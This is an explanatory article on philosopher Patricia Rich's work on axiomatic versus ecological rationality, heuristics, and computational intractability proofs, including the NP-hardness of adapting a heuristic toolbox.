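# Patricia Rich on bounded and ecological rationality, and the argument for computational limits on AI

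## Background: standards of rationality and the cost of computation

Patricia Rich is a philosopher who studies how agents with limited time, information and computing power can still be rational. In 2024 she and five co-authors published *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They argue that nobody can feasibly build a human-like AI by having a machine learn from data, because the learning would take an impossible amount of computation. Most of her earlier papers are not about AI. They concern a dispute between economists and psychologists about what makes a choice rational, and how a mind could acquire good ways of choosing.

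Rich received her doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2015. On her University of Bayreuth staff page, she describes the dissertation as an attempt to reconcile the most influential concepts of rationality in economics and psychology. She held research posts in Bristol (2015–16) and Hamburg (2017–19), and became junior professor of philosophy of economics at Bayreuth in the winter of 2019–20.

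### Rationality as coherence

Axiomatic rationality is the view that behaviour is rational if it obeys formal rules of coherence. The best-known rules belong to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* presents as a theory of choice between prospects. A prospect $P$ is a list of possible consequences $x_i$, each with a probability $p_i$. If $u(x_i)$ is a number for how much the agent values a consequence, the expected utility of the prospect is

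$$V(P) = \sum_i p_i \, u(x_i).$$

If utility equals euros, a gamble with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20 has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to 0, so the agent should prefer the even gamble.

An agent can satisfy the theory without using this formula. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions chooses exactly as if maximising some $V$. The preferences must be complete (the agent can rank any two prospects, ties allowed) and transitive (if it ranks P above Q and Q above R, it ranks P above R). If Q lies between P and R, some gamble on P and R must be exactly as good as Q. Mixing the same third prospect into both P and Q, in the same proportion, must not change their ranking.

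Suppose Anna prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. We can't represent her preferences by giving higher numbers to the drinks she prefers, since the number for tea would have to be larger than itself. She also looks exploitable. If she starts with tea, she pays a cent to swap it for juice, another cent to swap the juice for coffee, and a third to get her tea back. Philosophers call someone in this position a money pump.

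The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer doubts that real people become money pumps. *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (Gigerenzer 2019) reports a literature search that he carried out with Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig. Among more than 100 studies of intransitive choice, they found no case of anyone becoming a money pump. They also found over 1,000 articles on preference reversals, where people rank two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks. Only four of these tested whether the reversals cost anything, and the reversals largely disappeared once people could lose money by them or got feedback. Gigerenzer concludes that there is little evidence that incoherence does harm, but grants that this is not evidence that it is harmless. The result on reversals also gives defenders of the axioms some support, since they would predict roughly this: people tend to stop being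 incoherent when they notice that it is costing them money.

Some apparent violations of the axioms are only changes of mind. The axioms govern preferences at a single moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, so a person who prefers tea to coffee at nine and coffee to tea at noon does not violate them.

In 1954, Leonard Savage extended expected utility theory to cases where the agent supplies her own probabilities. He thought the theory applied only to what he called small worlds, where the agent knows every possible state of affairs and every consequence of her actions. Outside small worlds, he thought, nobody can decide by considering every possibility in advance. His examples were a chess game and a picnic.

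### Rationality within limits

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, started from that difficulty. In 1955 he proposed replacing the all-knowing agent of economics with one limited to the information it can get and the computing power it has in the environment where it lives (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This idea is called bounded rationality. His best-known suggestion was satisficing, which means deciding what would be good enough, looking at the options one at a time, and taking the first that meets that standard. Someone who wants a two-room flat for under €900 can stop at the first one they find, without ranking every flat in the city.

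Researchers have since developed Simon's idea in several ways. Many economists still treated rational choice as maximising, but counted the time and effort of thinking against the benefits of a choice. The current form of this approach in cognitive science is resource rationality. Gigerenzer and his colleagues dropped maximising and proposed ecological rationality, the view that a way of deciding is rational to the degree that it works well in the environment where someone uses it. They study heuristics, which are simple procedures that use little information and need not find the best answer.

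The recognition heuristic is one of the simplest heuristics. As Gigerenzer and Goldstein (2011) state it in *The recognition heuristic*, a person who recognises only one of two objects should infer that it scores higher on whatever is being judged. They apply it to a tennis match between Andy Roddick and Tommy Robredo. Someone who has heard only of Roddick bets on him. By 2010 the two had played 25 sets against each other, and Roddick had won 24.

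The rule has also done well over whole tournaments, which is stronger evidence than one lopsided pairing. Scheibehenne and Bröder (2007), in *Predicting Wimbledon 2005 tennis results by mere player name recognition*, asked 79 amateur players and 105 laypeople which names they knew. Ranking the Wimbledon players by how many people recognised them predicted the winner in 70% of the matches. This was at least as accurate as the official rankings and the tournament seedings, but less accurate than betting odds.

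Picking the player one recognises works because of the guesser's environment. Herzog and Hertwig (2011), in *The wisdom of ignorant crowds*, explain that newspapers write more about players who win, so the players a layperson has heard of tend to be those with better past results. The rule loses its value where fame doesn't track success. It is also useless to an expert who has heard of everyone, and to a novice who has heard of neither player. Gigerenzer and Goldstein therefore consider relying on recognition ecologically rational only if the recognised object scores higher in clearly more than half of the relevant pairs.

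It may seem that a heuristic can at best save effort at some price in accuracy. Gigerenzer disputes this with a standard result from statistics, which splits the error of a prediction into three parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions vary from one sample of data to another. A model with many adjustable parameters can have low bias and still predict badly because it has fitted random noise in its sample. In one study, managers used a simple rule that classified customers as inactive if they had bought nothing for nine months. The rule predicted future purchases better than a standard statistical model that had more information.

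Rich has been sympathetic to this programme, though less convinced that it is a revolution. Her abstract for *New Philosophical Underpinnings for Ecological Rationality*, from her time at Bristol, places the programme in a tradition going back to Aristotle, who also took rationality to be the use of one's capacities to serve one's ends. One of her papers, whose abstract appears on the philosophers' directory PhilPeople, adapts a formal framework to compare the axiomatic and ecological approaches. Another, *Axiomatic and ecological rationality*, weighs the advantages and disadvantages of each and proposes a hybrid that uses the axioms to evaluate the processes agents might use.

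### Mental abilities as computational problems

To make the idea of "too much computation" precise, cognitive scientists describe a mental ability as a problem with an input and an output, without specifying how the brain gets from one to the other. For the tennis guess, the input is two names plus the set of names a person recognises, and the output is one of the two names. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, describe rational action in the same way. The input is an agent's representation of its situation together with the actions open to it, and the output is an action that is rational given these. Each theory of rationality defines "rational" differently.

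Once a problem has this form, we can ask how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size $n$ of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps is at most a constant times some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if such a method exists for it, and intractable otherwise.

Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second. A method that needs one step for every combination of $n$ yes-or-no facts takes $2^n$ steps, so it finishes in about 13 days with 50 facts but needs about 40 trillion years with 100. A method that takes $n^3$ steps handles 100 facts in a millisecond. Better hardware hardly helps the slow method, since a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

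A problem can be tractable even if it has astronomically many candidate answers. A list of $n$ names has $n!$ possible orders, which for 50 names is about $3 \times 10^{64}$, yet a computer can alphabetize the list with a few hundred comparisons, examining at most a tiny fraction of those orders.

Gigerenzer's own examples of intractability are a little careless. One is a politician who wants the shortest tour of 50 cities and faces some $3 \times 10^{62}$ routes. The number of routes doesn't make the problem intractable, since the 50 names can be listed in even more orders and are still easy to alphabetize. Nobody has to check every route, either. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson found the provably shortest tour of 49 American cities in 1954. Gigerenzer also calls it intractable to check whether someone has a preference between every two of the billion or so websites that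 existed in 2016. No human being could do this, but the number of pairs grows only as $n^2$, so the problem is tractable in the technical sense. One computer making a billion checks a second would need about 19 years, and two thousand of them would need less than four days.

The shortest-tour problem is one of the hard ones for a different reason, which is that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. If any NP-hard problem had a polynomial-time method, every problem in NP would have one, and P (the class of problems that can be solved quickly) would equal NP. The claim that NP-hard problems are intractable therefore depends on P and NP being different, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

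Researchers can show that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be NP-hard into the new one, not the reverse. Rich and colleagues illustrate this with a child who colours maps with three crayons so that no two neighbouring areas match, and a parent who struggles to schedule deadlines and appointments. Suppose the parent finds a quick way to turn any scheduling problem into a map, and a quick way to read a timetable off the finished colouring. Then a child who could colour every map quickly would also solve every scheduling problem quickly. Since scheduling is NP-hard, map colouring must be too.

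A proof of this kind is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works for every map, but many maps are easy, and a child may only ever encounter those. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) therefore treats hardness results as limits on the size of the cases that a finite system can comfortably solve. It adds that a problem that is hard in general can become feasible when certain features of its input stay small.

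### The case against maximising

Maximising expected utility is intractable in general, as a short reduction shows. The satisfiability problem is to decide, for a statement built from $n$ yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not", whether any combination of answers makes it true. This problem is NP-hard. Now suppose that a fair coin settles each fact and that an agent is offered two options. A bet gives 1 unit of utility if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, while a safe option gives $1/2^{n+1}$ for certain.

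There are $2^n$ equally likely combinations. If just one of them makes the statement true, the bet is worth at least $1/2^n$, which is twice the value of the safe option. If none does, the bet is worth nothing. An agent that always picks the option with the higher expected utility therefore solves the satisfiability problem, and no fast method can solve it for every statement unless P equals NP.

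Computing $V$ is hard because there are so many possible situations, not because of the sum in the formula. The sum is quick to compute from a written list of consequences and probabilities. But a short description of the world in terms of 100 facts allows $2^{100}$ situations, and the reduction shows that no shortcut for going through them works in every case.

An agent that accepts a nearly optimal option could ignore stakes as small as these, but settling for an approximation does not generally avoid the computational difficulty. Gigerenzer cites proofs that drawing probabilistic conclusions from a Bayesian network, a compact way of storing beliefs about many connected facts, is NP-hard, and that approximating those conclusions is also NP-hard.

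Simon argued that classical rationality required too much computation even before the technical notion of tractability existed, and he adopted that notion soon after it appeared. Others have since used intractability to argue against the axioms of rationality themselves. Gigerenzer holds that nobody can be obliged to do what no mind or machine can do. Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that maximising is intractable in most situations and that Savage's axioms are therefore implausible. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, later the first author of the 2024 paper on AI, had already made tractability a test for every theory of the mind. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, examined the thesis that only tractably computable functions can describe cognitive systems.

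A hardness proof for maximising expected utility concerns inputs and outputs, so it applies to anything that reliably produces the maximising choice, whether by calculation or by instinct. It therefore still applies if, as economists since Milton Friedman have usually replied, people do not calculate expected utilities but behave as if they did.

A better reply is that coherence alone takes no effort, because an agent that is indifferent between all options satisfies every axiom. Coherence becomes hard when an agent's choices must also reflect detailed beliefs and definite goals. Critics who infer that the axioms are implausible from the fact that maximising is intractable need this extra requirement. The requirement is reasonable, since an agent indifferent to everything would not survive long, but it is not in the axioms.

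Another limitation is that the result concerns only the worst case. The proof does not show that maximising utility is beyond a creature whose problems happen to be easy. In the experiments of *Computational complexity drives sustained deliberation*, a 2023 neuroscience paper, animals came close to true utility maximisation on problems deliberately kept small enough to allow it. Anyone who uses the proof against the axioms therefore needs some account of which problems people actually face.

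Supporters of heuristics face the same demand. Applying the recognition heuristic takes almost no computation, but evolution or learning has to supply a set of such rules and match them to the right situations. Between 2019 and 2021, Rich, van Rooij and others proved that this task, too, is intractable in general.

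## 2013 to 2016: comparing axioms with heuristics

Rich was still a doctoral student when she took up the dispute between the axiomatic and ecological approaches. In *Comparing the axiomatic and ecological approaches to rationality* (Rich, 2014), she argued that the two sides agree on far more than they think. Defenders of heuristics lacked the exact definitions of rationality that defenders of axioms had, so she defined both approaches in one formal language. She then proved that they agree when they evaluate the same situation. She submitted the paper to the journal *Synthese* in November 2013, and it came out online a year later and in print in 2018.

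### A mind in a context

The language is the state-context-property framework, or SCOP. The physicist Diederik Aerts developed it from work on the foundations of quantum mechanics, where measuring a particle changes it. Asking a person a question can have a similar effect. Someone with no view on nuclear energy, for example, may form one because they are asked about it in a survey.

In Rich's version, the changing system is a human mind. At any moment the mind has a state $s$, which includes its beliefs, goals and moods, and a context $m$, which includes everything relevant outside the mind, such as other people and the agent's own body. Each pair $(s, m)$ leads to further pairs $(s', m')$ with some probability. For example, a chess position changes what a player is thinking, and the player's move then changes the position.

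Users of the framework decide how much one such transition covers, which can be a single glance at the board or a whole game. Axioms like transitivity require this flexibility. Nobody can violate transitivity in one choice between two drinks, so the transition has to include several choices. The theorems use only ordinary expected values and don't require the quantum mathematics.

A problem $P$ maps the agent's initial situation to a valuation $v$, which assigns each situation that could result a number for how good it is. For the tennis guess, $v$ could be 1 if the person names the winner and 0 otherwise. The agent tackles the problem with a procedure, which an algorithm $A$ carries out. Let $A(s, m, s', m')$ be the probability that running $A$ in $(s, m)$ leads to $(s', m')$.

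To bring in the axioms, Rich defines a function $\tau(s, m, s', m')$ that equals 1 if the move from $(s, m)$ to $(s', m')$ violates none of them and 0 if it violates at least one. The expected obedience of the algorithm is then

$$\tau^{\Sigma}(A, s, m) = \sum_{s', m'} A(s, m, s', m') \, \tau(s, m, s', m').$$

(Rich writes integrals where this formula has a sum.) Since $\tau$ is always 0 or 1, expected obedience is the probability that a procedure violates no axiom. Rich describes it more loosely, as how likely a procedure is to obey "more of the axioms". The formula doesn't quite measure this, because a procedure that always violates exactly one of four axioms scores 0, the same as one that always violates all four.

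An ecological evaluator looks at a whole unit $U = (P, A, (s, m))$, meaning an algorithm applied to a problem in a situation, and scores it in three ways. Accuracy is the expected value of the result:

$$\alpha(U) = \sum_{s', m'} A(s, m, s', m') \, v(s', m').$$

Speed, $\beta(U)$, could be the negative of the running time in seconds. Efficiency, $\gamma(U)$, is roughly how useful the information was, divided by how much of it the algorithm looked up. One unit is at least as ecologically rational as another if it scores at least as well on all three measures, and more rational if it also scores strictly better on one. Rich gives no rule for comparing an accurate, slow procedure with a fast, inaccurate one, because the psychologists had not offered such a rule either.

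### The two agreement theorems

Rich's first theorem is that if two procedures are equally fast and equally efficient in the situations a set of axioms is meant for, one has at least as high an expected obedience as the other if and only if it is at least as ecologically rational.

The proof depends on how she defines an axiomatic theory. Besides the axioms and their intended contexts, a theory includes a problem $P$, and the valuation that belongs to this problem is $\tau$ itself. A result is worth 1 if it obeys the axioms and 0 if it doesn't. We can therefore put $v$ in place of $\tau$:

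$$\tau^{\Sigma}(A, s, m) = \sum A \, \tau = \sum A \, v = \alpha(U).$$

Expected obedience now equals accuracy. The two procedures are equally fast and efficient, so the more accurate one is more ecologically rational, and if they are equally accurate, they are equally rational.

Suppose two procedures for choosing between gambles are equally fast and efficient, but the first obeys the axioms with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. These probabilities are the procedures' expected obedience. If the goal is to obey the axioms, they are also the procedures' accuracy, so both evaluators prefer the first.

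The second theorem compares procedures that are certain to obey the axioms. If one is both faster and more efficient than another, it is more ecologically rational. Someone who judges only by the axioms would rate a procedure that takes two seconds the same as one that takes an hour, while an ecological evaluator would prefer the faster one.

### What the agreement depends on

The ecological evaluator agrees with the axioms because Rich has made obedience to them the evaluator's goal. An evaluator with another goal may disagree. Suppose the procedure that obeys with probability 0.7 earns €12 on average, and the one that obeys with probability 0.9 earns €10. An ecological evaluator who cares about money now prefers the less obedient procedure. An agent that always chose the smaller of two sums of money would do very badly as an investor, but it would obey the axioms of expected utility theory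 perfectly, since it would maximise a utility function on which less money is better.

The theorem assumes that whatever the axioms are designed to achieve is valuable, which Rich calls "a reasonable and not very strong assumption". She supports it by noting that commonly used axioms have independent justifications. Logicians justify rules of inference by proving that they lead from truths only to truths, and expected utility theory has von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. She also notes that the psychologists never really explained what they meant by accuracy. It seems to be something neutral, like utility, so an ecological evaluator has no reason to exclude any particular goal.

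This supports the claim that coherence has some value. It doesn't show that an ecological evaluator would choose coherence as her only measure of accuracy, which the theorem requires. The theorem does show that the ecological approach is general enough to include the axiomatic one as a special case. Rich's conclusion that the disagreement is largely superficial goes further than the theorem supports, because much of the dispute is about which goals to use.

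Gigerenzer would object that the axioms are not the right standard for most decisions. He confines them to Savage's small worlds, such as a lottery with printed odds. Savage himself gave two exceptions, playing chess and planning a picnic. Chess has too many possible sequences of moves to go through, and nobody planning a picnic can foresee everything that might happen. Gigerenzer argues that the axioms cannot guide decisions in either kind of case.

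This objection doesn't refute Rich's theorem, because she never treats axioms as universal rules. The theorem applies only to the contexts the axioms are intended for, and if Gigerenzer is right, those are just the small worlds. But then it applies to little of ordinary life, and Rich doesn't estimate how much. Gigerenzer cites her paper only for a remark about the "boldest claim" of ecological rationality. He takes this claim to be that the goals of rationality extend from coherence to performance. In her paper, the boldest claim is that accuracy, speed and efficiency all have value, which she considers hardly controversial.

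Gigerenzer's other argument is that studies have found little harm from violating the axioms. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig describe the literature search behind this argument in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. In one of the four studies that tested whether preference reversals cost anything, people reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first, but less than 5% of the time after nine rounds in which they lost money by doing so. The three psychologists also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for cases where incoherence had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions, only one of which warranted a closer look.

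They add cases in which incoherence looks sensible. In one, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would take an apple if there were two. The guest prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second, which violates a standard rule of consistency. Rich's framework has a good answer. Taking the last apple leaves the next guest with none, so it leads to a different situation from taking one of two, and the guest can value the two situations differently. But if we can always describe the outcomes more finely, we can make almost any behaviour look coherent, and the axioms then rule out very little.

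### The differences that remain

Rich thinks two differences between the approaches are real. First, the axioms apply to outcomes, whereas an ecological evaluator judges the process that produced them. A terrible method can produce a coherent set of choices by luck, just as a good method can occasionally produce a poor one. Second, an outcome either satisfies the axioms or violates them, whereas ecological rationality comes in degrees.

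The first theorem leaves out both differences because it compares procedures by their expected obedience to the axioms. Rich acknowledges that traditional theorists rarely discuss processes, but she thinks nothing in their approach prevents them from doing so. The theorem therefore shows that the ecological approach agrees with a version of the axiomatic approach that Rich has already brought somewhat closer to it.

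On both points Rich prefers the ecological side. She wants a theory of rationality to help people improve, and people can change their methods more directly than their results. It also helps them to know that one method is better than another, even if neither is perfect. Ecological evaluators have to name the process and context they are judging, while the intended context of an axiom often goes unstated. Rich blames this omission for some poor criticism of expected utility theory, such as the charge that it ignores people's concern for others.

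### Judging methods by coherence

By 2016 she was arguing for combining the two. *Axiomatic and ecological rationality* starts from the same practical aim and considers the arguments against each approach. It concludes that both are usable and that each can incorporate important insights from the other. In *Helpful Rationality Assessments*, a blog post about the paper, Rich (2017) explains the hybrid using an imaginary friend, Alex, who gets most of her beliefs about current affairs from headlines in her Facebook feed.

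Rich takes from the ecological approach the idea of evaluating Alex's strategy instead of her individual beliefs. The strategy is compared with realistic alternatives, such as Alex reading her more conservative brother's feed or watching the news on television. This comparison doesn't require a sharp line between rational and irrational strategies.

Rich disagrees with the ecological approach about relying on accuracy, because often nobody can measure it. We can't know for certain which education or climate policy Alex ought to support. Even complete knowledge of the future economy would not be enough to determine which pension or insurance she should choose, since that also depends on her goals and how much risk she can tolerate. Logic and probability theory provide a test of coherence that needs none of this information. If reading both feeds can be expected to make Alex's beliefs less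 incoherent, Rich considers that a good reason to call it the more rational strategy.

The weakness of the purely ecological approach is that its main criterion is often impossible to apply. An evaluator who relies on coherence can apply her criterion much more widely, but she may approve of judgments that are consistent but wrong. Rich accepts that risk and grants that coherence cannot guarantee accuracy.

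In her own example, coherence could easily favor the opposite choice. Alex's beliefs may fit together if she reads only her own partisan feed and become contradictory if she adds her brother's. By the standard of coherence, she should then stick to her own feed, even if reading both would leave her better informed. Arkes and colleagues give a stark example. Someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS, and gives a 1% chance that it does, is coherent. Someone who gives 99.9% to the claim that it does and 1% to the claim that it doesn't is incoherent, since the numbers add up to more than 100%, but is much closer to the truth.

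They also report a study of 125 academics, almost all economists, that compared the consistency and accuracy of their beliefs about prostate cancer screening. The correlation was zero, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. This is one study on one topic, but it gives some reason to doubt that coherence can stand in for accuracy. The hybrid seems strongest for preferences, where there may be no correct answer to measure against. For Alex's factual beliefs, a friend could at least check a sample of the headlines.

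Rich tested the method on preferences herself in *Coherence and Correspondence Decision Criteria*, a set of conference slides from her time at Bristol. She simulated how several simple procedures would choose between every pair from a set of 171 lotteries. One of them was the priority heuristic, which Gigerenzer, Hertwig and Eduard Brandstätter had proposed in 2006. It first compares the worst outcomes of two lotteries, and if the difference is large relative to the top prize, it takes the lottery with the better one. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of those outcomes, and if they differ by more than ten percentage points, it takes the lottery with the lower probability. Further steps compare the best outcomes.

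Three of her lotteries show how this goes wrong:

- A pays $10.60 for certain.
- B pays $11.40 with probability 0.97 and $1.90 with probability 0.03, which is worth $11.12 on average.
- C pays $310, $230, $170 or $130 with probability 0.15 each, and otherwise nothing. It is worth $126 on average.

The heuristic selects A over B because A's worst outcome is much better. It selects B over C because the difference between $1.90 and nothing is small compared with a top prize of $310, and B's worst outcome is less likely. But it selects C over A because A's worst outcome is its only outcome, and so is certain. These choices form a cycle, like Anna's preferences among tea, coffee and juice.

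Cycles of this kind appeared in 101,253 cases, or about 12% of all possible sets of three lotteries. Rich then tested whether they reduced expected winnings. Where the heuristic violated transitivity, its choices earned on average 64% of the available expected money, compared with 95% where it did not. With other factors held equal, a transitivity violation was associated with a drop of about 28% in expected value. Violations of the rule about mixing in a third prospect were associated with a drop of about 30%. She concluded that the heuristic is hard to defend as a guide to good choices, and that measuring performance directly had vindicated the axiomatic test.

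This is a useful but limited answer to the claim that incoherence does no harm. The simulated chooser never learns, while the people in the experiments on preference reversals did. All the probabilities were known, so the test covered only small worlds, where Gigerenzer was willing to let the axioms apply. The results also don't show that a coherent procedure is a good one. A rule that always takes the lottery with the largest possible prize never violates transitivity, but it would give up a certain $1,000 for a one-in-a-million chance of $1,001.

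Coherence can also be hard to check, because comparing beliefs in pairs isn't enough. For example, "the shop or the café is open", "the shop is shut" and "the café is shut" are consistent two at a time but inconsistent together. Deciding whether a large set of such beliefs can all be true is the satisfiability problem again. An evaluator can avoid this problem by counting violations in small groups, as Rich did with her lotteries, but may miss contradictions that involve more beliefs. Arkes and colleagues instead attribute the difficulty to the number of pairs of beliefs a person would have to compare, but comparing all the pairs is tractable for the same reason as Gigerenzer's comparison of websites.

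### How the right heuristic gets to the right place

In her 2015 conference abstract on the philosophical roots of ecological rationality, Rich replied to philosophers who found the idea contradictory. They objected that nobody deserves praise for succeeding through the unconscious use of evolved heuristics. She answered by citing a line of thinkers from Aristotle through Cicero to Robert Nozick. Aristotle held that humans are rational by nature and that they ought to use their abilities well. He didn't conclude from people's failures to use them well that people aren't rational by nature. Rich finds the same distinction in ecological rationality, along with the same habit of comparing better with worse. She reads Nozick as updating Aristotle with what we now know about natural selection. In her view, Philip Kitcher, who wanted epistemology to draw on science and help people reason better,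 is not an Aristotelian, but his position fits comfortably with the others.

She thought the psychologists should also adopt these philosophers' holism, their view of rationality as a feature of a whole agent living a whole life. Research on heuristics had mostly studied one narrow task at a time. In the laboratory, the experimenter picks the task and can say which heuristic suits it, but elsewhere the agent has to notice what sort of situation she is in and use a suitable procedure, often without conscious deliberation. Rich had already suggested in the Synthese paper that how a mind selects its procedures can itself be evaluated.

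In her abstract, Rich credits this concern to Wallin and Gärdenfors, two cognitive scientists at Lund University. In *Smart people who make simple heuristics work* (2000), they argued that judging the success of simple heuristics requires knowing how people choose a relevant one and learn which cues matter. They saw these abilities as the core of ecological rationality. Rich's papers up to 2016 compare procedures that an agent already uses or could adopt, but leave open how the agent would come to have the right one for the situation.

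## 2019 to 2021: why good heuristics are hard to acquire

Gigerenzer and his colleagues think of the mind as having an adaptive toolbox, a stock of heuristics and a way of choosing among them. They credit evolution and learning with fitting the toolbox to its environment. A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen asked how much computation this fitting would take. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, argued that the fitting is intractable. In the university's announcement, *Hard to solve a Rubik's cube?* (2017), Iris van Rooij said that supporters of heuristics had long been ahead of other theorists of rationality but had "now lost their lead".

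Rich joined the group for the follow-up, *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019). They strengthened the proof and asked what it means for philosophy. They were writing for naturalists, who want a theory of rationality to rest on facts about how people think, and who hold that people ought to reason in a certain way only if they can.

Heuristics seem to pass this test easily, since anyone can bet on the more famous tennis player. But a naturalist can't yet say that people ought to rely on heuristics if nobody can explain how people acquire the right ones and match them to situations.

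### The toolbox as a formal problem

Rich and colleagues describe an environment with four sets. $E$ contains events, and each situation in $S$ specifies which of those events are present. $A$ contains actions, and $D$ specifies which actions are satisfactory in each situation.

They model a heuristic as a fast-and-frugal tree, which is a short list of cues, each paired with an action. Each cue is the presence or absence of a single event. The agent goes down the list and takes the action paired with the first cue that holds, or a default action if none does. In *Adapting the Adaptive Toolbox* (2015), the master's thesis behind the 2018 paper, Sweers found that eight of ten well-known heuristics, including the recognition heuristic, can take this form.

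A toolbox $T$ is a set of such trees plus a selector, which is a tree that picks a heuristic instead of an action. If $T(s)$ is the action that the toolbox ends up taking in situation $s$, its ecological rationality is the share of situations in which that action is satisfactory:

$$er = \frac{|\{s \in S : T(s) \in D(s)\}|}{|S|}.$$

Suppose a traveller has to decide whether to trust strangers who offer help. The example has three events and four situations. The traveller uses a decision tree with one cue, trusting strangers who smile and refusing help from the rest.

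| Situation | Smiles | Asks for money | Knows a friend | Satisfactory action | Tree's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | trust | trust |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | refuse | trust |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | trust | trust |
| 4 | no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

The tree is right in three of the four situations, so its score is 0.75. No tree with two cues does better, but a tree with three cues is right in all four: trust a friend's acquaintance, refuse anyone else who asks for money, trust anyone else who smiles, and refuse the rest. A toolbox can do the same with two simpler heuristics. If the stranger asks for money, its selector picks "trust only a friend's acquaintance". Otherwise it picks "trust people who smile".

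Toolbox adaptation is the problem of finding such a toolbox. The input is an environment, limits on the number and length of the heuristics, and a minimum score $er_{min}$ greater than 0. The output is a toolbox within those limits that reaches the minimum score. The definition does not specify whether evolution, learning, culture or some mixture of them produces the toolbox.

With ten possible actions, Rich and colleagues count 1,080 possible toolboxes for one event and 56,109,040 for five. For 40 events they give $6.0 \times 10^{86}$, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, and for 100 events $2.9 \times 10^{198}$. The larger figures need some caution because the published count grows by a factor of about $10^{38}$ between five and ten events but only about $10^{12}$ between ten and twenty, which is odd when its growth is supposed to accelerate. The proof doesn't depend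 on these counts, and a problem with a huge number of candidate solutions can still be easy, as alphabetizing names is.

### Why the problem is NP-hard

The proof is a reduction from Dominating Set, an NP-hard problem. An example is deciding whether $k$ fire stations can be placed in a group of villages so that every village either has a station or has a neighbour with one.

Sweers shows how to turn any such map into an environment. Each village becomes a situation in which the events present are that village and its neighbours. The satisfactory actions are to send help from the village itself or one of its neighbours. The toolbox may contain only one tree with $k-1$ cues, so the tree can include at most $k$ actions, including the default.

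If $k$ stations can cover the map, a tree whose actions name those $k$ villages gives a satisfactory action in every situation. Conversely, if a tree of this size gives a satisfactory action in every situation, the villages named in its actions cover the map. A fast method for finding good trees would therefore also be a fast method for placing fire stations.

The argument still works if the toolbox needs to be right only half the time. In Sweers's example, a minimum of three stations is needed to cover seven villages. She adds seven dummy situations, each with its own event and its own satisfactory action, so a tree now has to succeed in seven of 14 situations. But an action that suits a dummy adds only one success, and naming a village that is still uncovered would add at least as many, so the dummies don't make the original problem any easier.

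### Which assumptions help

Many environments may have no good toolbox, but Rich and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard even when one is guaranteed to exist. Suppose a method quickly found a good toolbox whenever one existed. We could run it on any environment, stop it at its time limit, and check its answer, which is easy to do. If it had not found a good toolbox, we would know that none existed, so the method would also solve the general problem.

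Letting the toolbox evolve along with a slowly changing environment doesn't help either. Suppose a fast method could always repair a good toolbox after a change to a single event, situation or action. We could then start with a nearly empty environment, add the parts one at a time, and repair the toolbox after each addition. This would quickly produce a good toolbox for the whole environment. No fast method can do that in general (assuming, as throughout, that P differs from NP), so some of the repairs must be hard.

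In Sweers's proof, the original tree relies on a cue that holds in almost every situation. Then a new situation arises in which only this cue holds, but a different action is satisfactory. Because of this one small change, the tree can no longer use the cue as before and needs a new set of cues that covers all the old situations. Finding that set is the fire-station problem again, and a process that makes only small improvements can easily get stuck on it.

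The problem remains NP-hard with only two actions, with only one heuristic, or with heuristics so simple that each always takes the same action.

The limit on length matters more. If a tree can be any length and some tree is right in every situation, there is a fast way to find one. We look for a cue with an action that is satisfactory wherever the cue holds, put it next on the list, cross out the situations it settles, and repeat. For the traveller, this can produce the three-cue tree above. This method no longer works if the tree must be short or if every tree makes some mistakes. But supporters of heuristics can hardly give up the limit on length, since using little information is part of what they mean by a heuristic.

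Sweers found restrictions that make toolbox adaptation tractable. If there are few pieces of information and few actions, a method can try every toolbox. There can also be many pieces of information if they fall into a few groups whose members always vary together. The total number of actions doesn't need to be limited if only a few are satisfactory in each situation.

She doubts that the real world contains few pieces of information, since the front page of a newspaper has more than a hundred. Groups of related information are more plausible, but her proof requires perfect correlation within each group. This method also works only with very few pieces of information, because by her formula, ten pieces of information and ten actions allow about $2 \times 10^{26}$ trees.

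### Objections to the proof

Supporters of heuristics say that a toolbox should be good enough, but they never said it must reach a particular score. Rich and colleagues reply that without any minimum, an agent who never did anything satisfactory would count as rational. They add that their theorems hold for any fixed minimum above zero, so the theorems don't require a toolbox to be perfect.

This answers most of the objection, but a low minimum score is easy to reach when there are few actions. If every situation has at least one satisfactory action, an agent with two actions can score at least 0.5 by always taking the one that works more often, and an agent with ten can score at least 0.1. A low minimum is therefore hard to reach only when there are many actions or when some situations have no satisfactory action.

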